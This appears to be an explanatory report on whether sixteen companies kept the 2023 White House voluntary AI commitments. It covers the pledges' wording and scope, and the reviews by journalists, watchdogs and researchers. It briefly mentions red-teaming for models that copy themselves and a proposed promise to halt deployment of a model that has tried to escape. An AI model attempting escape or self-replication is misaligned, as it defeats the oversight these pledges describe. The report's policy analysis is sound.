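# Whether companies kept the 2023 White House AI commitments: the assessments and their findings

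## The eight commitments and the sixteen companies that signed

The 2023 White House AI commitments are eight voluntary promises that technology companies made to the Biden administration about how they would build, test and release artificial intelligence. Seven companies made them on 21 July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises include testing models for dangerous abilities, labelling AI-made pictures and supporting work on climate change. No law requires the companies to keep them, and the White House appointed nobody to check whether they did.

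The commitments date from the height of the rush into generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) describes companies racing to launch ever bigger models while regulators came under pressure to act, in a country that has usually let its technology giants regulate themselves. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to press them on their responsibilities. The administration also consulted twenty other governments while drafting the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Officials expected laws to follow the commitments, which that fact sheet calls a "bridge to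 government action".

### What the companies promised

The eight commitments take up about three pages of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the July announcement. They are grouped under safety, security and trust, and each has a headline and at least a paragraph of detail.

Safety:

1. Companies will red-team their models or systems, using both their own staff and outside experts. Red-teaming means deliberate attempts by testers to make a model or system behave harmfully, in order to find its flaws.
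2. Companies will work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous new abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

Under the first pledge, testers are to examine whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, whether it helps hackers, what it can do when connected to tools or physical machinery, whether it can copy itself, and whether it discriminates. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary from that week by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that many AI companies were already red-teaming before they made the pledge.

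In the second pledge, companies also promised to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Four of them acted within a week of signing: on 26 July 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) lists its aims as safety research, agreed best practices, sharing knowledge with policymakers and academics, and using AI to address society's biggest problems. These aims closely match several of the pledges. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum admits only companies that can show they are able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to its *Membership* page. In mid-2025 that page still listed only those six companies, so the other ten signatories were outside the Forum.

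When the first companies signed, the government had no obvious body for them to share information with. The US AI Safety Institute, which tests models, was created later within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute then signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff examine the two companies' models directly. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The centre is still part of NIST, which describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025).

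All sixteen signatories belong to the Institute's Consortium, a large membership group of companies and public bodies that helps develop guidelines and standards. The Consortium is distinct from the Institute itself, and joining it is a much smaller step than giving government testers access to a model.

Security:

3. Companies will invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and from their own insiders. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model.
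4. Companies will give outsiders a reason to look for flaws in their AI systems and report them. The usual instrument is a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

The White House calls model weights "the most essential part of an AI system" in its September fact sheet. Companies that made the third pledge agreed to restrict access to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and handle the weights in a suitably secure environment. They can still publish their weights for anyone to download, provided the release is intentional and the security risks are considered first.

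A company can meet the fourth pledge by creating a new bounty, contest or prize, or by adding its AI systems to a bug bounty it already runs. The flaws covered include "unsafe behaviors" of the AI system, a broader category than software vulnerabilities, because a chatbot can give out instructions for a weapon even when its code works as written.

Trust:

5. Companies will develop ways for people to tell whether audio or visual content came from AI, using watermarks, provenance data or both.
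6. Companies will publish reports on what their significant new models can and cannot do, which uses suit them and which do not, and what risks they pose to society.
7. Companies will give priority to research on the societal risks of AI, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Companies will develop and deploy advanced AI to help with "society's greatest challenges", such as climate change, the early detection of cancer and cyber threats.

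In the fifth pledge, a watermark is a signal embedded in the content that identifies it as AI-made. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file that describes how the content was made. The main industry standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Companies also promised tools for checking whether a picture or recording came from their own systems. The mark must identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The pledge does not cover written text.

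Companies usually publish the reports promised in the sixth pledge, called "transparency reports" in the White House text, as system cards or model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Each report should include the company's safety evaluations (except details too dangerous to publish), the limitations that affect which uses are appropriate, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies are also supposed to disclose their red-teaming procedures in these reports, so the first pledge depends in part on the sixth.

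The last two pledges are much looser. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. The eighth adds commitments to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology.

### Who signed, and when

The signatories came in over twelve months:

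- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.
- 26 July 2024: Apple, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records.

These companies are in different businesses. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection, Cohere and Stability AI started as AI model developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, and they run the cloud data centres that other companies rent to train and operate theirs. Meta earns most of its money from advertising on its social networks, and Apple from selling phones and computers. Adobe, IBM, Palantir and Salesforce sell software, much of it to other businesses, and increasingly build AI into it. Nvidia designs the chips that most large models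 run on. Scale AI became known for data labelling, which means organising people to sort, rate and annotate the examples used to train models.

All sixteen companies nevertheless made the same eight pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider this one of the main faults in the commitments' design, since stronger protection for model weights means little at a company that mostly doesn't develop models. The fifth pledge has a similar problem because, by their count, only eight of the sixteen made models that produce audio or images.

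The administration seems to have anticipated some of this. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the second group, adds a line to the preamble recognising that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" and redefines which models the pledges cover. It does not say which pledges matter for which kind of company.

The group of signatories has also changed in practice, though not formally. By the first anniversary of the commitments, Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of Inflection, had left to lead AI work at Microsoft, and Inflection declined to tell MIT Technology Review what it had done about its pledges.

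Sixteen companies also initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine companies signed both sets. The seven that signed only the Seoul commitments include xAI, Mistral AI and Samsung.

### No deadline, no monitor, no penalty

The companies said they were making the commitments immediately and intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House text sets no deadlines for specific steps, such as having a working watermark or opening a bug bounty.

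The document does not require companies to report their progress on the commitments. Under the sixth pledge, companies publish reports on new models, but these reports need not say whether a company protects its model weights or talks to the government. No official is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken a pledge, and the document sets no penalty for breaking one.

The July text describes the commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations and says that managing the risks will take new laws, oversight and enforcement. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order on AI that built on the commitments and placed some duties on companies and many on federal agencies. President Donald Trump later rescinded it. Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the commitments, because the companies had made them separately.

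With no monitor, outsiders had to rely largely on what the companies published, and apart from the reports on new models, the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company that guarded its weights very well but said nothing about it would look the same from outside as one that had done nothing. Companies have good reasons to keep some information private, since a detailed description of security measures could help thieves, but those reasons hardly apply to information about training programmes for workers, for example. Wang and colleagues propose that in future each company should publish a report six months after signing that states what it did for each promise.

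Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce have voluntarily released statements about their conduct under the commitments. Anthropic also keeps a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its public promises. The companies chose their own formats for these accounts, and Wang and colleagues disagreed with several of the claims in them.

### The assessments, by date

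With no official check, journalists, campaigners and academics did the checking from public evidence and from what companies chose to tell them. The main dates are:

- July 2024: MIT Technology Review asks the seven original signatories what they have done in the first year, has outside experts read the replies, and gives a verdict pledge by pledge.
- July 2024: Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* draws on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rates AI companies' safety efforts at AI Lab Watch, and Grant Fergusson of the digital-policy group EPIC.
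- 27 November 2024: Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, sets the companies' own reports of compliance beside warnings from their former employees and board members.
- 31 December 2024: Wang and colleagues stop collecting evidence for their study, which scores all sixteen signatories on thirty yes-or-no questions drawn from the wording of the pledges.
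- 15 October 2025: the study of Wang and colleagues appears in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.

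## What the wording binds companies to do

A company can break a pledge only if the wording rules something out, as it does in some of the eight pledges. A signatory that joined no forum for safety standards would have broken the second pledge, whatever its intentions. It is much harder to say what would break the general commitment to protecting children, mostly because of the verbs each commitment uses.

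### Firm verbs and soft ones

| Strength | Wording | Pledge | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite act | "establish or join a forum or mechanism" | 2 | Belonging to no such forum |
| Definite act | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | 6 | Releasing such a model without a report |
| Effort | "work toward information sharing" | 2 | Making no attempt at all |
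| General support | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | 7 | Perhaps abolishing the team |

A single pledge can contain both firm and weaker commitments. In the headline of the second pledge, companies promise only an effort, but in the paragraph below it they firmly promise to join a forum. The eighth pledge has its stronger wording in the headline, where companies are to "develop and deploy" advanced AI for society's greatest challenges. In the paragraph below, they only "agree to support research and development" of such AI, which a grant to a university would seem to satisfy.

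One sentence in the second pledge doesn't commit companies to anything, because it says only that the forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new abilities and threats. Wang and colleagues still made that sentence one of their thirty indicators, and nine of the sixteen companies lost a point on it.

The choice of verb could have legal consequences. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note on the July text, points to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, which has previously treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as a possible unfair or deceptive practice. The Commission could presumably enforce commitments to definite acts most easily, because it would struggle to prove that a company had not "generally" supported something.

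Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar distinction days after the announcement in *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!* (2023). He called most of the commitments vague enough for the White House and the companies to declare success without doing much new, but he considered the one on watermarking concrete and measurable.

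The fifth pledge requires companies to mark content only from systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and it sets no date for developing a watermarking system. A company can therefore put off this duty for as long as it takes to develop one.

### Which models the pledges cover

A scope clause near the top of the July text further limits the pledges that mention particular models. They apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

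The clause excluded every model then on the market. That week, CNAS (2023), a Washington national security think tank, pointed out that the clause also excluded any future model that merely equalled GPT-4. CNAS thought it would also leave out systems built for a narrow purpose, which the think tank considered important to regulate too.

The September text compared models with the most advanced one the signing company itself had produced, instead of with the industry frontier. The White House did not explain the change in the document, but the likely reason is that few companies in the second group were competing with GPT-4, so some might never have built a model that the July clause covered.

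Inflection, for example, announced on 22 November 2023 that it had finished training Inflection-2. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) describes the model as "substantially more capable" than Inflection-1, which then ran the company's chatbot, Pi. The company called Inflection-2 the second most capable language model in the world, behind GPT-4. The September clause therefore covered it, but the July clause did not.

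But Inflection had signed in July. Taken literally, the July text required no red-teaming and no public report for Inflection's best model to date. If the company had signed seven or eight weeks later, it would have owed both when it released the model. Inflection did not try to use this gap. In its announcement, it cited the July commitments and promised rigorous evaluation. Neither the July nor the September document settles whether the September clause replaced the July one for the first seven companies.

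Neither clause includes a way to measure power either. Inflection AI reported 89.0 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, against 95.3 for GPT-4, but warned that the scores were not directly comparable because OpenAI had used a private set of questions. GPT-4's lead was clear enough on other tests, but if two models were closely matched, a company could largely decide for itself whether its new one was "overall more powerful".

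"Current" is ambiguous too. If it means current in July 2023, the clause covers more and more models as ordinary ones overtake GPT-4. If it means current on the day of release, the clause covers only a model that beats everything else available, so it never applies to a company whose models are always second best. The September text is similarly unclear when a company releases a smaller, cheaper model after its flagship.

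The scope limit applies to the pledges on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports, which all contain the words "within scope" or "in scope". The pledges on information sharing, societal research and society's greatest challenges have no such wording. The limit therefore narrows most of the pledges that set definite duties, while the two vaguest pledges cover everything a company does. To deal with this limit, Wang and colleagues judged each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, meaning its most prominent or capable one. They accept that other models may also have been in scope.

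The September text covers more models, but its requirements are looser. Companies must give "significant attention" to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Adobe, for example, could reasonably argue that it did not need to test whether Firefly, its image-generation model, can copy itself. Red-teaming and information sharing must also be consistent with privacy law, regulations and contracts.

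Wang and colleagues quote the July wording on red-teaming in their criteria and apply it to all sixteen companies, so the September signatories faced a stricter test than they had agreed to. This may not have changed many scores. For Adobe, the researchers found no relevant evidence on the range of risks tested.

### How much is enough

The text sets no threshold for success, even for a model that plainly falls within scope. Red-teaming could mean two employees trying out prompts for an afternoon or fifty specialists working for three months. The British law firm Slaughter and May observed that the pledge gives no detail about what the testing will look like or who will do it. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the commitments call for outside oversight without naming an auditor.

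The pledge lists subjects for red-teaming but sets no minimum amount, so anyone scoring it has to decide how much is enough. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point for them because they found no evidence that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, all of which the pledge lists.

The text also does not connect the tests to the decision to release a model. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, noted that companies did not promise to brief senior managers on the results before a launch. They also did not promise that outside experts would test the final version rather than an earlier one that might still change. On the wording alone, a company could find that its model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, report as much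 of this as is safe to publish, and release the model anyway without breaking the red-teaming or reporting pledge. The introduction to the July document mentions a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, but that sentence is not in the list of commitments.

The watermark must be "robust", but the document does not define the word. Ng described a hypothetical company that watermarks its output but lets customers pay for unmarked files, and he called that a weak system. Under the commitment's wording, an assessor could fail a company that has no watermark, but whether the paid exemption breaks the commitment is a matter of opinion.

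The commitments set no minimum payment for bounties and don't list which flaws must qualify. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch told Transformer that a bounty arguably complies even if it excludes many flaws in the models themselves.

The bounty pledge clearly requires a company to create a new bounty or extend an existing one, but does not require both. Adobe met that wording by adding Firefly to its existing programme. Wang and colleagues departed from the wording by scoring each option as a separate indicator, so Adobe received half marks.

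### One pledge on three readings

Lawyers distinguish between reading a promise literally, by its words alone, and reading it purposively, by what it was meant to achieve. An assessor can also read it strictly and expect every element to be met in full. Each of these readings gives a different result for the second pledge, on sharing information.

At the end of 2024, Amazon and Adobe both belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's Consortium. Amazon was also in the Frontier Model Forum. Adobe worked with other companies on the C2PA provenance standard and held an annual event with government.

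On a literal reading, all sixteen signatories kept the pledge, including both companies. The Consortium helps develop standards, which is what the text requires of a forum, and "work toward" does not require companies to reach the goal.

On a purposive reading, the pledge means that a developer that finds a dangerous ability, or a new way round its safeguards, should warn others who may face the same problem. Adobe fails this test because Wang and colleagues saw no evidence that the Consortium circulates sensitive information of this kind and, as far as they could tell, Adobe's work on C2PA involved only public information. Amazon passes because Wang and colleagues accept that the Frontier Model Forum, to which it belongs, shares information on risks among its members. Seven companies met the test: the Forum's six members, and Stability AI for commitments on sharing information about child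 sexual abuse material.

On a strict reading, a company must share non-public information with both other companies and governments, through a lasting arrangement. Amazon fails on this reading too, because the researchers found no evidence that it shared such information with government in this way. Only Anthropic and OpenAI pass, through their agreements with the Institute.

So the number of companies that kept the pledge is sixteen, seven or two, even though their conduct is the same in each case. Wang and colleagues split the pledge into four indicators and add up the points instead of using these three labels. Adobe scored 25% and Amazon 75%.

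The purposive reading seems the fairest of the three. A literal reader has to overlook the headline, which calls for sharing information about safety risks, and a strict reader has to treat "work toward" as if it meant "achieve". But a purposive reading requires someone to decide what the purpose was. Meta claimed to have kept the pledge by publishing material about its models' abilities and limitations. The researchers gave it no credit because they counted only information that was not already public. That condition is sensible, since nobody should publish a working method for defeating safeguards, but the pledge does not contain it.

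### One text for sixteen different businesses

The third pledge, on guarding unreleased model weights, is a reasonable demand on OpenAI. Palantir also signed it, though Wang and colleagues did not consider the company a frontier model developer.

It is hard to tell what the pledge on weight security required of Palantir. The September scope clause compares a new model with the company's own best existing one, and a company that produces no models has nothing to compare. The detailed scores give Palantir all three points for weight security by default, so the points reflect a pledge that did not apply rather than any action by the company. In the same table, Palantir is the only company with 100% for this pledge, ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet the paper's main text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero, and the wording of the pledge does not settle which score is right.

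The pledge to protect model weights also fits Meta awkwardly, because Meta has released the weights of some of its most advanced models for anyone to download. The pledge covers only unreleased weights, so it commits Meta to protecting a model's weights only until Meta releases them. Ee and O'Brien noted that the commitments contain no details on how a company should decide whether to release its weights, a question on which the seven original signatories disagreed.

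A common text can be useful because a software company that trains no large models today may do so in two years, and it will already have promised to protect them. Wang and colleagues accept that the pledges could help in this way but remain sceptical. They prefer commitments written for each company, or for each role in the supply chain. The same administration set a precedent with the White House's 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties, matched to the platforms they run.

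### The case for loose wording, and the case against

The best argument for the loose wording is that it allowed a quick agreement. The White House wanted companies to take "steps now" while it worked on regulation, and it had an agreement about two months after the chief executives visited in May 2023. Negotiating a minimum number of testers or a minimum bounty with seven competing companies would surely have taken longer. Several people made this case to Transformer a year later, adding that the commitments were more flexible than legislation and gave policymakers a prototype.

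The state of the science was another reason for caution. The July text calls the evaluation of models "an open area of scientific inquiry", and any particular figure for how much testing is enough would have been hard to defend in 2023. A detailed rule might have locked companies into a poor method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than reducing their legal risk, and keep their practices consistent across countries.

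President Biden had nevertheless presented the commitments to the public as "real" and "concrete". Wang and colleagues warn that a company's public commitment may create an illusion of significant action when nothing has changed. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, suggested at the time in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that the commitments might guide later regulation, or might forestall it if legislators saw companies "falling in line on their own". Vague commitments could therefore mislead Congress too, because companies appear to be in line when their promises are almost impossible to break.

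Commitments can also be flexible without being this vague. Wang and colleagues argue that a commitment can state its goal and the evidence that would show success without dictating the method, and that the details can go in an appendix. For red-teaming, a commitment might let each company test as it likes but require it to publish who did the testing, which dangers they tested for and how long the testing lasted. Adding such a clause would probably not have delayed the July announcement by much.

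The argument from speed has weakened over time, because it justified loose wording as a temporary measure until regulation arrived. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, describes a federal vacuum after President Trump revoked the earlier executive orders, and says California has partly filled it with a state law, SB 53. It rates the leading AI developers' voluntary commitments, including the 2023 ones, as "failing" on four of its six tests and "strained" on the other two. It also criticizes companies for revising their commitments unilaterally, under pressure from competitors that have already weakened theirs. The 2023 wording is loose enough that a company can lower its standard without revising the text.

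## The reviews made one year on

Journalists were the first outsiders to assess companies against this loose wording, in the July 2024 reviews by MIT Technology Review and the online publication Transformer. The regulatory news service MLex followed in November, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also wrote to companies in December. None of the four reported seeing a company's internal records.

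### What the companies told journalists

Six of the seven original signatories replied to Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review, whose article appeared on 22 July 2024. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, read the replies for the magazine, as did Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who later co-wrote the scoring study with Wang and colleagues. The verdicts were short, such as "Good" for red-teaming and "More work is needed" for information sharing.

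Heikkilä judged the replies against a short version of each pledge, which differs from the formal text. In the short version of the second pledge, companies commit to sharing information with other companies, governments, civil society and academia. This version omits the formal text's "work toward", which makes it stricter, but it was also easier to meet because companies could point to research with universities. The short version also has no scope clause, so the magazine did not have to decide whether each model was more powerful than GPT-4.

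The article gives no criteria for a "Good" verdict. Red-teaming seems to have earned one for the range of dangers that companies said they tested for, despite serious reservations from Hickok and Bommasani. Hickok wanted independent researchers to have broader access to the models. Bommasani wanted evidence that the companies' measures had the desired effect. For example, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic had said they worked with the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, and he wanted specifics on how that work reduced the risk to children.

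FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, summarises the magazine's other findings. Heikkilä found progress on cybersecurity, research into societal risks and watermarking, but wanted more work on public reports and on ways for outsiders to report flaws. Companies therefore did better on work they could do largely by themselves than on pledges that required them to open up to others. This fits the magazine's overall verdict that the commitments had brought better red-teaming and watermarks "but no meaningful transparency or accountability".

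Hickok saw "some good practices" in how companies treated their own products, but thought the companies were nowhere near good governance or the protection of rights. Brandie Nonnecke, who directs a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson said the administration was grateful for the progress that leading companies had made toward fulfilling the commitments, and that the president still wanted Congress to pass a law. In the remarks the magazine printed, she named no pledge that a company had kept or missed.

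Four months later Miller asked the original signatories much the same question for MLex. This time Inflection responded, with a general statement from its chief executive, Sean White, that the company was still working on safety evaluation, red-teaming and research. The other six gave details. Miller did not grade the pledges. She called the companies' claims good news for consumers, but devoted much of the article to people who thought self-regulation could not be enough.

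Miller also quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, who was more definite than Patterson. Buchanan said companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card or transparency report with each major new system. MIT Technology Review, however, had wanted more work on public reporting, among other areas. Buchanan was counting whether companies published a report at all, which is a much easier test to pass than whether the report contains everything the pledge requires.

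The two articles are less independent than they look, because the companies gave both journalists many of the same answers. A company statement repeated in several reviews is still only one piece of evidence. Google told MIT Technology Review that it contributed tools and resources to a national research computing project that "aims to democratize AI research". It told MLex the same thing in nearly the same words, and sent the Brennan Center another version in January 2025. OpenAI told both journalists about its preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

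### What critics and former employees said

Transformer relied mainly on people who monitor the companies and reached a harsher verdict, calling adherence "patchy". Its main source, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, said companies had repeatedly failed to meet the commitments. He also thought most companies were technically meeting most of them, though often weakly. These claims are compatible because seven companies made eight pledges each, so several of the 56 could be clearly broken while most were kept in some minimal way.

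Stein-Perlman used the formal text of the commitments as his standard. He looked for anything the text names that a company had not done. Microsoft and Meta, for example, did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. He also asked whether companies that had met the wording had done anything useful, which is why his assessment sounds much worse than "technically meeting most commitments" would suggest.

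Grant Fergusson of EPIC said the companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through. He also complained that outsiders did not know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what they tested for. Fergusson may well be right about the follow-through, but his second point weakens his first a little, because he could observe only that the companies had not disclosed this information.

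Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that "external assessments with teeth" would eventually be necessary. He did not rate any company's compliance. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon, instead called the commitments a foundation for work with policymakers in the United States and abroad. Transformer disclosed that its author's partner worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies under review.

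AI Lab Watch keeps a page that collects the promises AI companies have made. The page is not an assessment, and the site does not connect it to the scorecard on which it rates the companies. In a post announcing the page, AI Lab Watch argued that a company that identifies a good action should take it, announce it and, where relevant, show that it is doing so. The post also listed useful promises that no company had made, including a concrete promise on using external auditors and a promise to stop deploying a model that has demonstrably tried to escape.

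Miller noticed the same gap. None of the updates that companies sent her used the word "audit", although companies did mention testing by outside experts. Experts invited by a company usually examine what it asks them to, whereas an auditor would check whether the company had done what it promised. IBM told FedScoop that it opposed mandatory third-party audits, saying they would be burdensome for American companies.

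Former employees and board members are the only people in these reviews who had seen the companies from within. Miller drew on testimony that several of them gave to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024:

- Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said her time there had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".
- William Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, said companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing.
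- David Evan Harris, who worked at Meta on election interference and responsible AI, called voluntary self-regulation "a myth" and said his former teams no longer existed.

Their testimony is good evidence about the pressures on a company, but weaker evidence about whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. Harris left Meta in 2023, so most of what he saw there happened before the company signed or soon after. None of the three went through the pledges in the testimony Miller quotes. Miller also cites EPIC's complaint about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission, but by her account the reporting duties at issue came from Biden's October 2023 executive order, not the voluntary commitments.

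### The Brennan Center's request and its report

In December 2024 the Brennan Center seemed about to produce a more systematic review. Abdiaziz Ahmed, a technology policy strategist there, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments, the Munich election accord, or both. In the Munich accord of February 2024, 27 companies promised to limit deceptive AI content in elections. Ahmed asked the companies to address each numbered commitment separately and told them that a report in February 2025 would analyse their progress.

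His emails also listed the public material he had already found on each company. On the White House commitments, he had found an initial statement or press release for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and nothing for Inflection or Palantir.

The Brennan Center published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* on 13 February 2025. The report rates companies only on the Munich accord. It reaches no conclusion about the 2023 White House commitments and does not explain why the Brennan Center left them out. Readers could easily mistake its ratings for findings on the White House commitments, because each agreement contains eight commitments and many of the same companies signed both.

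The method is still a useful example of grading company replies systematically. The Brennan Center collected three sets of company statements: letters to Senator Mark Warner, updates on the accord's website, and replies to its own request. It rated each promise as met, partly met, or not met, and used "not applicable" for cases such as asking the chip designer Arm to moderate content. Each company's final score used its best rating from the three sets. The researchers assumed good faith and did not check claims against outside information, according to the methods appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

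Google's rating on public education depended on how much detail the company gave. In its website update, Google wrote that it supported media literacy efforts, and the researchers rated the promise "partially met". In its letter to Warner, Google mentioned election information panels and €25 million for media literacy, and the researchers rated the same promise "met".

The lowest rating, whose full label was "Commitment not met or no information provided", has a similar problem. Of these ratings, 65.5% went to companies that had sent no report and the other 34.5% to companies whose report skipped the promise. So none of them recorded a proven failure to keep a promise. Across the three sets of statements, companies addressed on average about two-thirds of their eight promises.

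### The companies' own progress statements

The Brennan Center did not grade the White House pledges, but it published the emails it received in a file that begins with Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025). Together with the companies' other statements, the emails show how differently companies understood what it meant to account for themselves.

| Company | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Update in autumn 2023; email in January 2025 | The email takes all eight pledges in turn |
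| Inflection | Email in January 2025 | All eight pledges, including work not yet done |
| Palantir | Email in January 2025 | All eight pledges, most of which it considers aimed at other kinds of company |
| Amazon | Email in January 2025 | General account of its practices, with details on its Nova models |
| Microsoft | Email in January 2025 | Only the Munich election accord |
| Anthropic | Web page, version of November 2024 | Practices grouped by theme, not by pledge |
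| Meta, OpenAI | Answers to journalists in July and November 2024 | Lists of activities, as the journalists summarised them |
| Salesforce | Update in autumn 2024 | Better red-teaming and less toxic output in one feature |

Google's email is among the fullest. Some of its claims are easy to check, such as the model cards it names and the security coalition it launched with other companies in July 2024, but others mostly repeat the pledge. Google wrote that it red-teams its frontier models for misuse related to elections, "societal risks, and national security concerns", which is close to the wording of the pledge, and it gave no results. It also listed its signature on the Seoul safety commitments as evidence for the information-sharing pledge, though making a new promise is weak evidence of having kept an old one.

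The claims in Amazon's reply also vary, within a few paragraphs, in how easily outsiders can check them. Amazon says its image model, Nova Canvas, attaches C2PA provenance data, which an outsider can test by generating an image and inspecting the file. It also says it carried out "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains", which outsiders have little way to check.

Anthropic (2024) set out its commitments on a web page called the Transparency Hub. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* counted 72 promises there, made over sixteen months. The page groups the company's practices by theme, such as risk assessment or security, and most themes have notes naming related codes and agreements. The notes cite the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments many times but never the 2023 White House commitments, which appear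 only in a list at the end of the page. The page is detailed, but readers have to work out for themselves which practices correspond to a particular White House pledge.

A company can also change its page at any time. In March 2025 the White House commitments disappeared from Anthropic's hub, apparently without notice. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported the removal, citing findings by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). Even if it was a mistake, anyone planning to use the page as evidence would have needed a saved copy. Anthropic still maintains the hub, last updated on 23 July 2026, and still arranges it by theme.

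FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would stick to the commitments under Trump. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Salesforce sent remarks about responsible AI or working with the government but did not answer directly.

### What a company's reply can establish

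A company's reply to an assessor is most useful when it points to something an outsider can check, such as a published report, a bounty that is open for submissions or membership of a named forum. The evidence is then the report, bounty or membership itself, and the reply only helps the assessor find it.

Admissions are also valuable, since a company has little reason to invent a failing. Eighteen months after pledging to use outside testers, Inflection told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system and was "exploring ways" to bring in independent experts to evaluate its models. In November its chief executive had told MLex that the company was continuing to work on "internal and external red-teaming", which doesn't strictly contradict the admission but gives a more favorable impression. Inflection's email to the Brennan Center also mentions "independent audits" without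 naming an auditor, so even a fairly candid reply needs checking.

Specific questions seem to get more useful answers than general ones. MIT Technology Review asked companies for details of their work and got long lists of activities. Transformer asked Meta about self-replication tests, and a spokesperson said the company did not specifically run them, though it did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which it considered a possible precursor. That answer revealed more about whether Meta met one requirement than most of the longer statements did. No reviewer asked every company a full set of such questions.

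Companies' replies cannot show how thorough a test was, whether a safeguard works, or what the company chose to leave out. They are a poor basis for ranking companies because each one decides what to mention, and a company with a large policy staff can write a longer answer. They also cannot show whether a company would have done the same without the commitments, a doubt Bommasani raised at the time.

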